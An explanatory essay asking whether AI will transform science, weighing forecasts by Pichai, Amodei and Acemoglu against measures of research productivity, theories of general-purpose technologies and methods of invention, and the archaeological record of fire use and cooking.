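# Could AI transform scientific research? The claims, the evidence and the record of earlier technologies

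## The claim that AI will transform science, and how scientific progress is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do tasks that people need intelligence for, such as reading, writing, recognising patterns and proving theorems. Scientists now use these systems in almost every discipline, from protein chemistry to weather forecasting. The heads of some AI companies expect AI to speed up discovery more than any earlier invention did. Economists who study innovation disagree about how much of this to believe. They disagree partly about AI and partly about what counts as scientific progress and how to tell whether it has sped up.

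### The claims

The best-known comparison comes from Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. At a Google town hall in 2018 he called AI "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". TechCentral reported him repeating the comparison at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020. In April 2023 he told American television that AI was "more profound than fire or electricity or anything that we've done in the past", and Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’...*, noted that he had been saying so for five years. In later versions, which leave out fire, AI is "the most profound technology humanity is ever working on" in a BBC interview reported by Fortune (2025), and "the most profound technology yet" in Business Today's *Sundar Pichai’s AI warning* (2026).

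Pichai was talking about humanity as a whole, not only science, and he attached no date or quantity to his comparison of AI with fire and electricity. (In 2018 he also used fire to make a point about danger: "Well, it kills people, too.") Nothing that happens in the next decade could therefore show him to be wrong. To test the comparison, someone would first have to work out how large the effects of fire and electricity were and how long they took to arrive.

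Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, made a much more definite forecast in October 2024. He wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could give "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years", roughly a tenfold acceleration that he calls the "compressed 21st century". He bases this mainly on the idea that a few key discoveries drive most progress in biology and that more talent would find them faster.

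People who quote this forecast often leave out that Amodei labels it a guess, and that the five to ten years start only when "powerful AI" exists. By this he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", able to do the whole of a biologist's job, including designing and directing experiments. He thought such AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. A slow year in biology therefore does not refute the forecast unless AI has already passed that threshold. He is also very sceptical that AI could fit a hundred years of progress into one, because experiments take time.

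At the other end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour, machinery and other inputs, by at most 0.66 percent in total over ten years. He called such effects "non-trivial but modest". In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025) compare this figure with Amodei's forecast and note that Acemoglu did not count any change AI might make to the process of science itself, because large advances of that kind "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame".

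Acemoglu and Amodei are therefore answering different questions, and both could be right. Acemoglu estimated the effects of AI taking over or assisting with ordinary work over a fixed decade, leaving science aside, while Amodei estimated what would happen to one science after AI reaches a level that he stipulates. They do disagree about whether AI will change research soon, but Acemoglu's view on that is a judgement he did not support with a calculation. Agrawal and colleagues think he is mistaken and that AI is already changing how scientists search through very large sets of possible molecules, designs and hypotheses, though they still regard human judgement as hard to replace.

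Agrawal and colleagues would call a doubling of long-run economic growth, from 2 to 4 percent a year, "transformational", because economies have found it difficult to raise that rate even slightly. This threshold is far lower than in science-fiction versions, but still very high. Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, spread over ten years, comes to less than 0.07 percentage points a year, about a thirtieth of that two-point increase.

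The claim that AI will transform science is about research in general, not just research on AI. AI companies also use AI to do AI research, and some people expect this to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which systems design and train their own successors. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google with researchers at MIT and elsewhere, treats that possibility separately from AI's help with scientists' work. The separation is sensible because AI laboratories run most of their experiments on computers, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. Faster AI research would presumably still give biologists better tools.

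### Three kinds of tool

"AI" in these arguments covers tools that work quite differently.

A specialised model is an AI system trained for one scientific task. The standard example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of the protein's function depends on that shape. Although a chain could fold in an enormous number of ways, AlphaFold predicts its final shape from the order of the amino acids. Its creators received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

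Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained mainly on text. They can read, write, reason and program across subjects. According to Walker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, a group of physicists reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a language model that was not built for particle physics, had found a pattern in formulas for how gluons scatter. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had studied these formulas for forty years.

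An agent is a language model that carries out a multi-step task on its own, using tools such as a code interpreter. Google's Co-Scientist combines several agents built on the company's Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Accelerating Scientific Breakthroughs with AI* (2026) presents it as a simulation of the scientific method. A scientist types in a research goal in ordinary language, and the system summarises the relevant literature, proposes hypotheses and suggests experiments to test them. In a case like this, the scientist still does the testing.

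Researchers tend to use the first two kinds for different jobs. Codreanu and colleagues studied a sample of 15 million interactions with Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. They found that scientists use language models for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data within a field. This difference affects measurement, because a tool that helps people write will quickly increase the number of papers, whether or not it helps them discover anything.

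### What the usual measures miss

Science has no natural unit of output. Amodei states his forecast in "years of progress", which is vivid but cannot be measured directly. People who want numbers use proxies instead.

The simplest way to measure scientific progress is to count papers. This is quick, but it gives a trivial paper the same weight as a great one. The count also depends on things other than discovery, such as how universities hire and promote. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, discuss what the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call the "production-progress gap". The gap is that the number of publications has grown by orders of magnitude over the past century, while measures of breakthroughs have stayed roughly flat. If this is right, paper counts were a poor guide to progress long before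 AI, and tools that draft text can only make them less reliable.

Citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, show only that other researchers noticed a paper. Researchers also cite papers to criticise them or out of habit, and a modest result in a crowded field can collect more citations than an important one in a small field. Citations also take years to accumulate, which makes it hard to use them to judge tools that are a year or two old. Castellacci and colleagues find that citations have shifted towards work done with AI, without a matching rise in novelty. They argue that AI raises the indicators that universities and funders can count most easily, while those that reflect the social value of research have not changed.

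Most people take scientific progress to mean discoveries, but counting discoveries requires someone to decide what qualifies. Amodei relies on his own judgement, and estimates that biology produces perhaps one major discovery a year. Prize committees also rely on judgement, usually decades after the discovery. Researchers who study science itself have tried to avoid this reliance with a "disruption" index, which is calculated from citation patterns. If later papers cite a paper without also citing the older works it drew on, the paper counts as having replaced those works, and its score rises towards 1. If they cite the older works as well, the paper counts as consolidating what was known, and its score falls towards −1.

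Science has become less disruptive by this index. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 105 studies of the question, the large majority of which report a decline. Some of these studies don't use citations and instead analyse the wording of patents or the similarity between successive car models. The count is not quite neutral, because three of the paper's five authors wrote the 2023 *Nature* article that made the decline famous. Critics have objected that old papers with no recorded references distort the trend, and one team found almost no trend between 1995 and 2015 after controlling for other factors. Defenders reply that the decline still appears in the critics' own data, and that most of it came before 1995.

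In a set of 41 million papers, the share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020. The absolute number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same while the total volume of research grew much larger. This changes how the other results in the inventory should be read.

### Research productivity

That comparison, of what comes out with what goes in, is the idea behind the measure that economists prefer. Research productivity is the growth of knowledge or technology obtained per researcher. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, start from a simple identity:

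growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If the growth rate holds steady while the number of researchers climbs, each researcher must be contributing less growth than before.

In the working paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity for the whole US economy by dividing growth in total factor productivity by the number of researchers that research spending could have hired. They calculated this number by dividing the spending by the wage of highly educated workers. It has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity has slipped. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, or a little over 5 percent a year. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

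Computer chips are the clearest single example of falling research productivity. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of 35 percent a year. That rate held steady from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. The amount of research that produced 35 percent annual growth in 1971 therefore produced about 2 percent by 2014. The factor of 18 depends on whose research is counted, but the most conservative calculation still gives a factor of 8.

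The decline in research productivity has exceptions. By one measure, research on cotton yields became more productive between 1969 and 2009, and cancer research did so for about a decade after 1975 before its productivity fell. Research productivity fell steadily in most of the other cases that Bloom and colleagues examined, including corn, soybeans, heart disease and the sales of American companies.

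One good objection is that the case studies track the wrong output, because breeders also work on resistance to pests and drought, which may do little for yields in an ordinary year. Clancy grants this in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, but notes that research effort on corn has grown between 6-fold and 20-fold. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the share of that effort aimed at yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95 percent, and he doubts that it fell that far.

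Another objection is that a steady flow of new ideas produces a falling growth rate. A cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10 percent to a book of 10 recipes but only 1 percent to a book of 100, despite being as inventive as ever. Clancy answers that researchers, unlike this cook, get better equipment as the economy grows, and that in standard growth models this should be enough to keep the growth rate steady. The objection still applies to the slogan that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues themselves remark that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

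In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) tracked the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research spending had risen. Firms that patented more also still grew faster, but the growth that firms achieved apart from their patenting fell. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can file for defensive reasons, so this evidence is not conclusive. It does raise the possibility that ideas have become harder to sell rather than to find, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* puts it.

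Research productivity also misses some scientific progress. When economists infer it from economic growth, it reflects only knowledge that somebody has used to make or sell something. A proof in pure mathematics or a better account of how galaxies form may not affect the measure for decades, if ever.

Despite these faults, the estimate that research productivity halves every 13 years explains much of the hope that people place in AI. Rich countries have kept growing by putting more people into research, which they cannot do forever, especially as their populations age. Software that does part of a researcher's work is another way to supply the effort. On the figures of Bloom and colleagues, a tool that doubled research productivity across the economy would make up for 13 years of decline, and a tenfold gain, which Amodei imagines for biology, would make up for about 43. If Fort and colleagues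 are right, the effect on growth would be smaller, because whatever already limits how much growth new ideas produce would limit the effect of these ideas too. To keep the economy growing at its present pace without adding researchers, AI would have to double research productivity again every 13 years.

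## One-off gain, general-purpose technology or method of invention

Whether AI could keep doubling research productivity depends partly on what kind of invention it is. Most inventions raise output once, but a few lead to further inventions for decades, and some make research itself easier. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) illustrate these three kinds with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope, and ask which one AI resembles.

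### Level effects and growth effects

Cheap light bulbs raised output per hour because people could see better and had fewer accidents. Productivity grew faster than usual while workplaces gradually adopted them. Once almost every workplace had electric light, productivity stayed higher but grew no faster than before. Economists call this a level effect. A growth effect makes output keep growing at a faster rate.

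A dynamo turns motion into electric current. Factories used to carry power from a steam engine to their machines through belts. Wires and motors usually wasted less of that power, and this saving alone would have been another level effect. But motors also let factory owners rearrange their machines, and reliable electricity prompted a long run of other inventions, such as furnaces that melt scrap steel. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. Growth stays high as long as new inventions keep arriving.

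The compound microscope did little for factories directly, but it made research more efficient. Baily and colleagues write that such inventions bring "a sustained increase in productivity growth". Whether they do depends on why research productivity falls, as a worked example with round numbers shows.

Suppose that knowledge grows by 2 percent a year, the number of researchers stays the same, and research productivity halves every 13 years. Without AI, growth falls to 1 percent after 13 years and to 0.5 percent after 26. If AI doubles what every researcher produces and then never improves again, growth jumps to 4 percent but falls back to 2 percent after 13 years and to 1 percent after 26. Growth stays at twice what it would have been without AI, but after 13 years it is no faster than it was before AI arrived.

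This calculation assumes that research productivity falls at the same rate over time, however much researchers discover. It is more natural to think that it falls because they have already made the easier discoveries. At 2 percent a year, knowledge grows by about 30 percent in 13 years, so research productivity would halve each time knowledge grew by another 30 percent. (It would be proportional to A^−2.7, where A is the stock of knowledge.) AI would then speed up the decline along with the discoveries, and growth would drop from 4 percent back to 2 in a little over nine years.

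The choice of assumption matters even more if the number of researchers keeps growing. Suppose their number doubles every 13 years, just enough to hold growth at 2 percent without AI. The table shows the yearly growth of knowledge in each case.

| Case | When AI arrives | 13 years later | 26 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of researchers, no AI, decline follows the calendar | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
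| Fixed number of researchers, AI, decline follows the calendar | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Fixed number of researchers, AI, decline follows ideas found | 4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Growing number of researchers, AI, decline follows the calendar | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Growing number of researchers, AI, decline follows ideas found | 4% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

When the number of researchers is growing, the effect of a single doubling depends on what drives the decline. If the decline depends on the passage of time, the doubling permanently raises growth to 4 percent, which is a growth effect. If it depends on how many ideas have already been found, growth drifts back towards 2 percent and knowledge ends up about 30 percent higher than it would have been without AI, which is a large level effect. It is hard to tell from the long-run trend which assumption is right, because discoveries accumulated as the years passed.

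Agrawal and colleagues use a more optimistic formula. They use the same growth equation as Bloom and colleagues, and calculate research productivity by multiplying four factors: how well scientists find questions, ideas and designs, and how fast they test them. Nothing in the formula makes research productivity fall as knowledge accumulates, so a lasting improvement in any factor raises growth permanently. This is a reasonable simplification for studying how AI affects each stage of research, but it makes the permanent rise in growth a result of the chosen formula rather than a finding about AI.

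In all of these cases, AI improves once and then stops. A tool that keeps improving could produce repeated doublings, which is why continual improvement is so important to the definition of a general-purpose technology.

### What counts as a general-purpose technology

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described a general-purpose technology as one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Electricity clearly meets this definition. Fire, writing, the railway and the light bulb are harder to classify, because whether they qualify depends heavily on how the definition is worded.

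Fire has many uses, including heat, light, cooking, pottery and metalworking, and it has led to other inventions. Whether it kept improving depends on whether "fire" means only the campfire, which has hardly changed, or also kilns and furnaces, which have changed enormously. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, argue that a general-purpose technology is a growing body of knowledge and not a single object. On that view, kilns and furnaces count as part of the technology, and fire probably qualifies. Even so, the list of general-purpose technologies that Baily and colleagues adapt from a 2005 book by the same three economists starts with the domestication of plants, around 9000 BCE, and leaves fire out.

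Writing is on that list and is an easier case. Traders, officials, priests and scholars all found uses for it, later scripts and materials made it cheaper and easier, and it is hard to imagine written law or banking without it. It is harder to say whether writing is also a method of invention. Baily and colleagues list those separately, based on their own judgement, and their oldest entry is Gutenberg's printing press. If printing made research more productive by spreading what people had written, writing presumably made it more productive too.

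The railway has essentially one use, transport, but almost every industry relied on it. Bekar and colleagues therefore offer two definitions of a general-purpose technology. The railway does not meet the narrow definition, under which such a technology "has many uses" across most of the economy, but it does meet the broad one, under which the technology "is widely used". They prefer the broad definition because they want to study how such technologies compete and combine, which is hard to do with only two or three examples in all of history.

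In an interview with EIG (2024), an American policy research group, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding said that electric vehicles are important but not general-purpose, because they are used only for transport. He suggested comparing two technologies by asking which one transforms the other. Advances in AI will change electric vehicles, he said, but better electric vehicles are not changing AI. This test is helpful for ranking two technologies, but less so for the railway, which changed many industries although it had only one use.

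The light bulb is less of a one-off than its role in the argument suggests. Nearly all work needs light, so the bulb was as widely used as any technology. Baily and colleagues concede in a footnote that demand for electric light led to central power stations, which is a very large follow-on effect. The bulb still resembles a one-off in that it had substitutes, such as gas lamps, and most of the later inventions depended on electricity rather than on the bulb itself.

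### Does the category explain anything?

The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. In a 2011 book that Bekar and colleagues quote, he points out that the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, had only one purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any effect. He also asks whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to belong in one class.

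To deal with the pen, Bekar and colleagues add to the original criteria. They list six characteristics of a general-purpose technology:

- It develops together with a cluster of supporting technologies.
- It makes many later inventions possible.
- Some of those inventions change society, politics or the structure of the economy.
- It has no close substitutes.
- It has a wide range of applications.
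- It starts out crude and becomes more complex.

The pen fails because a pencil or a ballpoint does nearly the same job. This is a good answer.

They respond to the cotton gin example by noting that the theory allows other inventions to have large effects too. They also accept that a general-purpose technology can spread without disrupting the economy. Lasers meet all six of their criteria, with uses in astronomy, shops and hospitals, but they fitted into existing ways of working and caused no upheaval. These replies preserve the definition but make it less informative. If inventions outside the class can have large effects and those inside it can spread without disruption, classifying AI as a general-purpose technology gives little indication of how much it will raise growth.

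Some economists avoid this problem by including the large effect in the definition, as *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) does. But then nobody can tell whether AI qualifies until the effect has occurred. Bekar and colleagues reject this approach because economists can no longer ask when general-purpose technologies have large effects if all of them do by definition.

Bekar and colleagues answer doubts about whether the histories are alike by saying that all theories ignore detail. Economists sort firms into monopolies, oligopolies and competitive industries even though no two firms are the same. This is a fair defence of classification in general, but a class is useful only if it helps people predict or explain something. The early mathematical models predicted that growth would slow down when a new general-purpose technology arrived and speed up later. Many of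 them relied on the assumptions that only one such technology exists at a time and that everyone recognises it at once. Bekar and colleagues regard both assumptions as false, and point out that most later models do not require a slowdown or a surge.

General-purpose technologies also differ greatly from one another. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that American firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, but that information technology seems to have been more revolutionary and came with a deeper productivity slowdown. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* points out that each technology provides a different benefit: steam supplied power, while the internet helped people communicate. Inventions that helped with similar tasks may therefore be a better guide to what AI will do for science than general-purpose technologies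 as a whole.

It is also hard to test whether something is a general-purpose technology at all. In 2004 the economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas looked at how often and how widely later patents cited patents on electricity. They found that electrical patents were less general than those in other fields, including chemistry, and concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definition. Bekar and colleagues object, convincingly, that inventors of dishwashers and televisions had no reason to cite a patent on electricity, and that the data left out computers and communications.

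They go further and argue that evidence can show that a technology belongs to the class but can hardly ever show that it doesn't, since later research may find a characteristic that earlier researchers missed. If they are right, a sceptic about AI could rarely establish more than that nobody has yet shown it to be a general-purpose technology.

### Hybrid corn and the method of invention

The idea of a method of invention has a longer history and bears more directly on science. Its standard example is hybrid corn. Breeders self-pollinate corn plants for several generations until they have uniform but fairly weak lines, then cross two or more of these lines. The offspring grow more vigorously and yield more than ordinary corn.

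In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches pointed out that hybrid corn was a method of breeding good seeds for particular places, not a single new seed that farmers everywhere could plant. The method made each new variety easier to invent, but breeders still had to repeat the work for each region's soil and climate, so farmers in Alabama got suitable hybrids years after farmers in Iowa.

Corn is also one of the crops for which Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity, in data that start decades after breeders adopted the method. A method of invention can evidently be very successful without stopping a later decline in research productivity. This fits the version of the worked example in which a better method brings a large level effect and growth then gradually falls back.

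Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied Griliches's idea to AI in 2019, before ChatGPT. They were writing about machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data without a programmer spelling out the rules. Much research consists of what they call "labor-intensive search with high marginal cost of search". A metallurgist looking for a stronger alloy, for example, has to make and test candidates one by one, and each test costs about as much as the last. A model that predicts which alloys are likely to be strong lets the metallurgist skip most of the tests.

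Specialised models resemble hybrid corn quite closely. The general technique is the same for proteins, alloys and weather, but each problem needs its own data and training, just as each region needed its own seed. A single language model, however, can help in many fields without retraining. If that help proves valuable, language models should spread through science faster than hybrid corn spread through American farming.

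Agrawal and colleagues call an invention that combines both kinds of effect a "general purpose meta-technology". A meta-technology is a technology for discovering other technologies, and it is general-purpose if it works across many fields. Their example is the printing press. Hybridisation would be a meta-technology with a narrow range. The combination is not rare. Printing, computers and the internet appear on both of the lists that Baily and colleagues give, and Kishtainy (2025) notes in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that general-purpose technologies often involve a new method of invention.

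The new term is useful mainly because it draws attention to complements, which Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to need as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Laboratories may need automated equipment that can run experiments as fast as AI proposes them, and scientists have to learn to use the AI tools. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the same advance in AI raises research productivity more when a larger share of scientists can use the tools.

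*This Time Is Different* (2026) challenges this expectation with an analysis of 4.8 million papers published between 1950 and 2024. Generative AI, which produces new text, images, code and other material, spread through the sciences faster and more evenly than earlier kinds of AI. Those usually required a computer scientist on the team, whereas teams using generative AI were smaller. The study suggests that scientists can now use AI without the complementary skills and resources it usually required.

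This is good evidence that generative AI is easy to start using, but weaker evidence that the complements have stopped mattering, because the study measured adoption and not what scientists gained from it. A scientist needs no new equipment to tidy up a paragraph with a chatbot, but still needs a suitable laboratory to test a thousand proposed molecules. People in small teams may also have been keener to use AI because they had fewer colleagues to ask for help.

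### The evidence on generative AI

Baily and colleagues concluded in 2025 that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) updated the evidence and stated the conclusion more cautiously, citing "suggestive evidence" that it is both.

The case is clearest for continual improvement. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months up to 2024. Hardware has improved too. A graphics processor performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, and one sold for roughly the same price in 2024 performed 15 trillion. The price of computing fell 24 percent a year over those 17 years.

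Baily and colleagues' examples of follow-on inventions include coding assistants, agents that handle medical paperwork, and software that lets robots interpret their surroundings. They also count ChatGPT, as an interface that made an existing model easier to use. Including ChatGPT seems generous, but the other examples are enough to meet the criterion.

They found wide adoption the hardest to establish. In a Census Bureau survey that represents American firms of all sizes, about 17 percent were using AI in March 2026. A November 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey put the share at 88 percent, probably because its respondents are mostly large companies. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it every day.

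To show that generative AI is also a method of invention, Baily and colleagues argue that it helps with four parts of research:

- **Observation:** it can fill in the damaged or blurred parts of an image, such as a picture of a distant galaxy.
- **Analysis:** it can measure the attitudes expressed in large collections of text.
- **Organisation:** it can help build "digital twins", computer simulations that stand in for some physical experiments.
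- **Communication:** it can draft literature reviews and grant applications.

These examples show that generative AI can do things researchers need, but not that it makes research more productive overall. Baily and colleagues themselves leave open whether AI saves any time on writing once people have checked and edited the drafts.

The figures they add are indirect. American patents related to AI rose by about 50 percent soon after 2018 and stayed at the higher level. But this surge came years before ChatGPT, and it mainly shows people inventing AI, not using AI to invent other things. There is also some tension between relying on patents here and the argument of Bekar and colleagues that patents are a poor guide to what electricity made possible. (Bekar and colleagues do accept patents as a minimum estimate of a technology's influence.)

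Scientists appear to account for 6.4 percent of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model, about seven times their 0.9 percent share of American employment. This is not strong evidence of heavy use by scientists, because Anthropic's researchers did not know the users' occupations. They matched each conversation to a task in a government database and divided it equally among all the occupations that list that task, so some of the "scientists" may well be programmers or students. The tasks that Baily and colleagues link most closely to discovery, such as building mathematical models, made up only 0.9 percent of all conversations.

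Early versions of their paper also cited a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. They withdrew the citation after his institution and prominent researchers questioned whether the work was genuine. The study would have been the kind of direct evidence the case needs. Without it, Baily and colleagues wrote in 2025 that credible evidence on how generative AI affects research efficiency would be "a timely contribution".

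Their evidence supports calling generative AI a general-purpose technology in the sense that Bekar and colleagues defend, because it is improving quickly, has many uses and has already led to other inventions. The claim that generative AI is a method of invention is plausible, but it is based on what the tools can do and how often people use them, not on measured gains in research productivity.

Baily and colleagues also doubt whether generative AI grasps the structure of what it describes, which it would need to do to find new scientific laws. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello without telling it the rules. The model could play sensibly in positions unlike those in its training. The researchers concluded that it had formed an internal picture of the game, while critics replied that it had only learned many rules of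 thumb. A small model of one board game is a weak basis for judging the systems of 2026. The pattern that GPT-5.2 found in the gluon formulas is more relevant, and it counts against Baily and colleagues' doubts.

They also warn that generative AI could do a great deal of good compared with a world without it and still leave the growth rate unchanged. Recent productivity growth already includes whatever machine learning, cloud computing and smartphones have contributed. If those contributions to growth are now fading, as they do with level effects, generative AI has to replace them before growth can rise.

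## Fire and writing: how large their effects were and how long they took

A technology can have enormous effects without ever causing fast growth if those effects arrive slowly enough. Pichai's claim that AI is more profound than fire is about the size of AI's effects, and a claim about their speed would need separate evidence.

Suppose an invention eventually multiplies what people can produce by ten. If this takes a million years, the invention raises output by an average of 0.00023 percent a year. If it takes 2,500 years, the average is 0.09 percent a year, and if it takes 50 years, 4.7 percent. The final effect is the same in all three cases, but people would notice it within a lifetime only in the last.

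The size of an effect also depends on when someone measures it. Gowlett (2016), in *The discovery of fire by humans*, counts even the internal combustion engine among the things that depend on fire. People accumulated the uses of fire over at least a million years. Comparing all of them with what AI does in its first decade would be unfair to AI, and archaeologists cannot identify fire's first decade to make a fairer comparison.

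### From using fire to making it

Our ancestors could use fire long before they could make it. Lightning starts many fires, and some hawks hunt the animals that flee from them. Gowlett thinks that early hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) began similarly, by searching burnt ground for eggs, lizards and other food. To make more use of fire, they had to carry it to where it was useful and keep it burning through seasons when there were no natural fires. Lighting a fire themselves was a further skill. Gowlett therefore treats the discovery of fire as a long set of processes rather than an event.

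The oldest strong evidence that hominins carried fire comes from Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa. Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, examined the bones of small mammals that owls had eaten there. Bone burnt until it turns white or grey glows under blue light when viewed through a red filter, while unburnt bone does not. All 32 white and grey bones tested from the older of two layers glowed, and an infrared test also indicated that every one had burnt. The bones lay about 30 metres from the entrance, too deep for a wildfire to reach, so hominins presumably brought the fire in.

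That layer formed at some time between 1.79 and 1.07 million years ago. Mehra (2026), *Ancient human ancestors may have first used fire 1.79 million years ago*, gives only the older limit in its headline. Marin-Monfort and colleagues favour a date near that limit because of the bones' position in the layer and the kinds of tools and animals found there, but they can firmly defend only the full range of about 700,000 years.

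At Gesher Benot Ya'aqov in Israel, about 780,000 years ago, hominins burned fires repeatedly in the same places, which suggests hearths. Nobody has found fire-starting tools there, so the hominins may have collected fire from the landscape each time.

The oldest good evidence of fire-making comes from Barnham, a disused clay pit in Suffolk, England. Nick Ashton of the British Museum and his colleagues described the site in *Nature* in December 2025. Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025) lists three finds: baked sediment about 415,000 years old, heat-shattered flint handaxes, and two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint.

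The sediment and the flint show only that something burned. Chemical analysis suggests that fire heated the same ground several times to more than 700 degrees Celsius, as repeated campfires would. The case for fire-making depends on only two small pieces of pyrite, about two centimetres long. Pyrite is extremely rare in the area, so somebody probably brought it there. Dennis Sandgathe, an archaeologist who has generally doubted claims of early fire-making, calls this "a pretty compelling argument" in Science News' *Neandertals mastered fire-making tools 400,000 years ago*.

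The people at Barnham belonged to another human species. Davis, in *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, reports that they were probably early Neanderthals. Barnham has produced no human fossils, so this identification is based on a skull of about the same age from another English site.

Before the discovery at Barnham, the earliest evidence of fire-making came from Neanderthal sites in France about 50,000 years old. There are at least two possible explanations for the gap of more than 350,000 years. The Leiden archaeologist Marie Soressi thinks it quite possible that people invented fire-making and then lost it, because so few of them were alive to pass it on. The tools may also have disappeared. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* points out that pyrite crumbles in humid air, so many pieces have probably disintegrated.

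Even the French evidence is open to doubt. It consists of wear marks on handaxes, and *Use it or lose it* objects that the researchers found no pyrite on the handaxes and did not run their comparison experiments blind. Without a reliable second date, nobody can say how quickly fire-making spread.

There is better evidence on how fire use spread. In *Middle Pleistocene fire use* (2021), MacDonald, Scherjon and colleagues found that traces of fire become common from about 400,000 years ago, at around the same time in Africa and western Eurasia. They argue that groups learned from one another. In Leiden University's *Widespread cultural diffusion of knowledge started 400,000 years ago* (2021), MacDonald says there is no sign that hominins travelled such distances themselves or that each group worked out the techniques alone. Their explanation may well be right, but with dates this old, "the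 same time" can cover many thousands of years.

If the dates from Wonderwerk and Barnham are correct, the oldest evidence of making fire is between 650,000 and 1.4 million years younger than the oldest evidence of carrying it. This is the gap between the finds rather than the inventions, and one new site can change it greatly, as Barnham did.

### Did cooking shape the human body?

The Harvard primatologist Richard Wrangham makes the boldest claim about the size of fire's effect, arguing that cooking changed human anatomy. In *Human adaptation to the control of fire*, Wrangham and Carmody (2010) begin with the observation that people today seem unable to live on raw wild food. Cooking makes starch 12 to 35 percent more digestible and egg protein 45 to 78 percent more. In a German survey of 513 people on long-term raw diets, about half of the women who ate only raw food had stopped menstruating,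 even though they had blenders and farmed food from all over the world, which no early hominin had.

Bodies can also adapt quickly to a new diet. Adults' ability to digest milk has evolved at least twice in the last 7,000 years in populations that keep dairy animals. Wrangham and Carmody therefore look for when hominins developed the smaller teeth and guts that suit soft, digestible food. They place this change at the appearance of *Homo erectus*, an extinct human species, nearly two million years ago. Its chewing teeth were smaller than those of any earlier hominin, and the shape of its ribcage suggests a smaller gut. Its brain averaged 849 cubic centimetres, compared with 601 for the earlier *Homo habilis*. The next species to appear, *Homo heidelbergensis*, had a larger brain but much the same teeth and gut, so they think cooking must already have begun.

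There are very few traces of fire from the period, which is an obvious problem for the idea that *Homo erectus* depended on cooked food. If it did, its camps should have had fires almost every day. Gowlett counts hundreds of archaeological finds from between two and one million years ago, and at most five of them preserve evidence of burning.

Wrangham and Carmody reply that traces of fire vanish easily. Almost every site left by much more recent hunter-gatherers in north-western Europe has burnt bone or shell, but direct evidence that these people controlled fire is extremely limited. This explains why a typical open-air site might show no trace of fire, but it is harder to apply to a cave rich in finds, such as the Caune de l'Arago in southern France, where archaeologists have more than half a million pieces of flint and bone and none of the burnt ones is older than 400,000 years. *On the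 earliest evidence for habitual use of fire in Europe* (2011) concludes that hominins first settled the cold north without using fire regularly. They could hardly have done this if their bodies already required cooked food.

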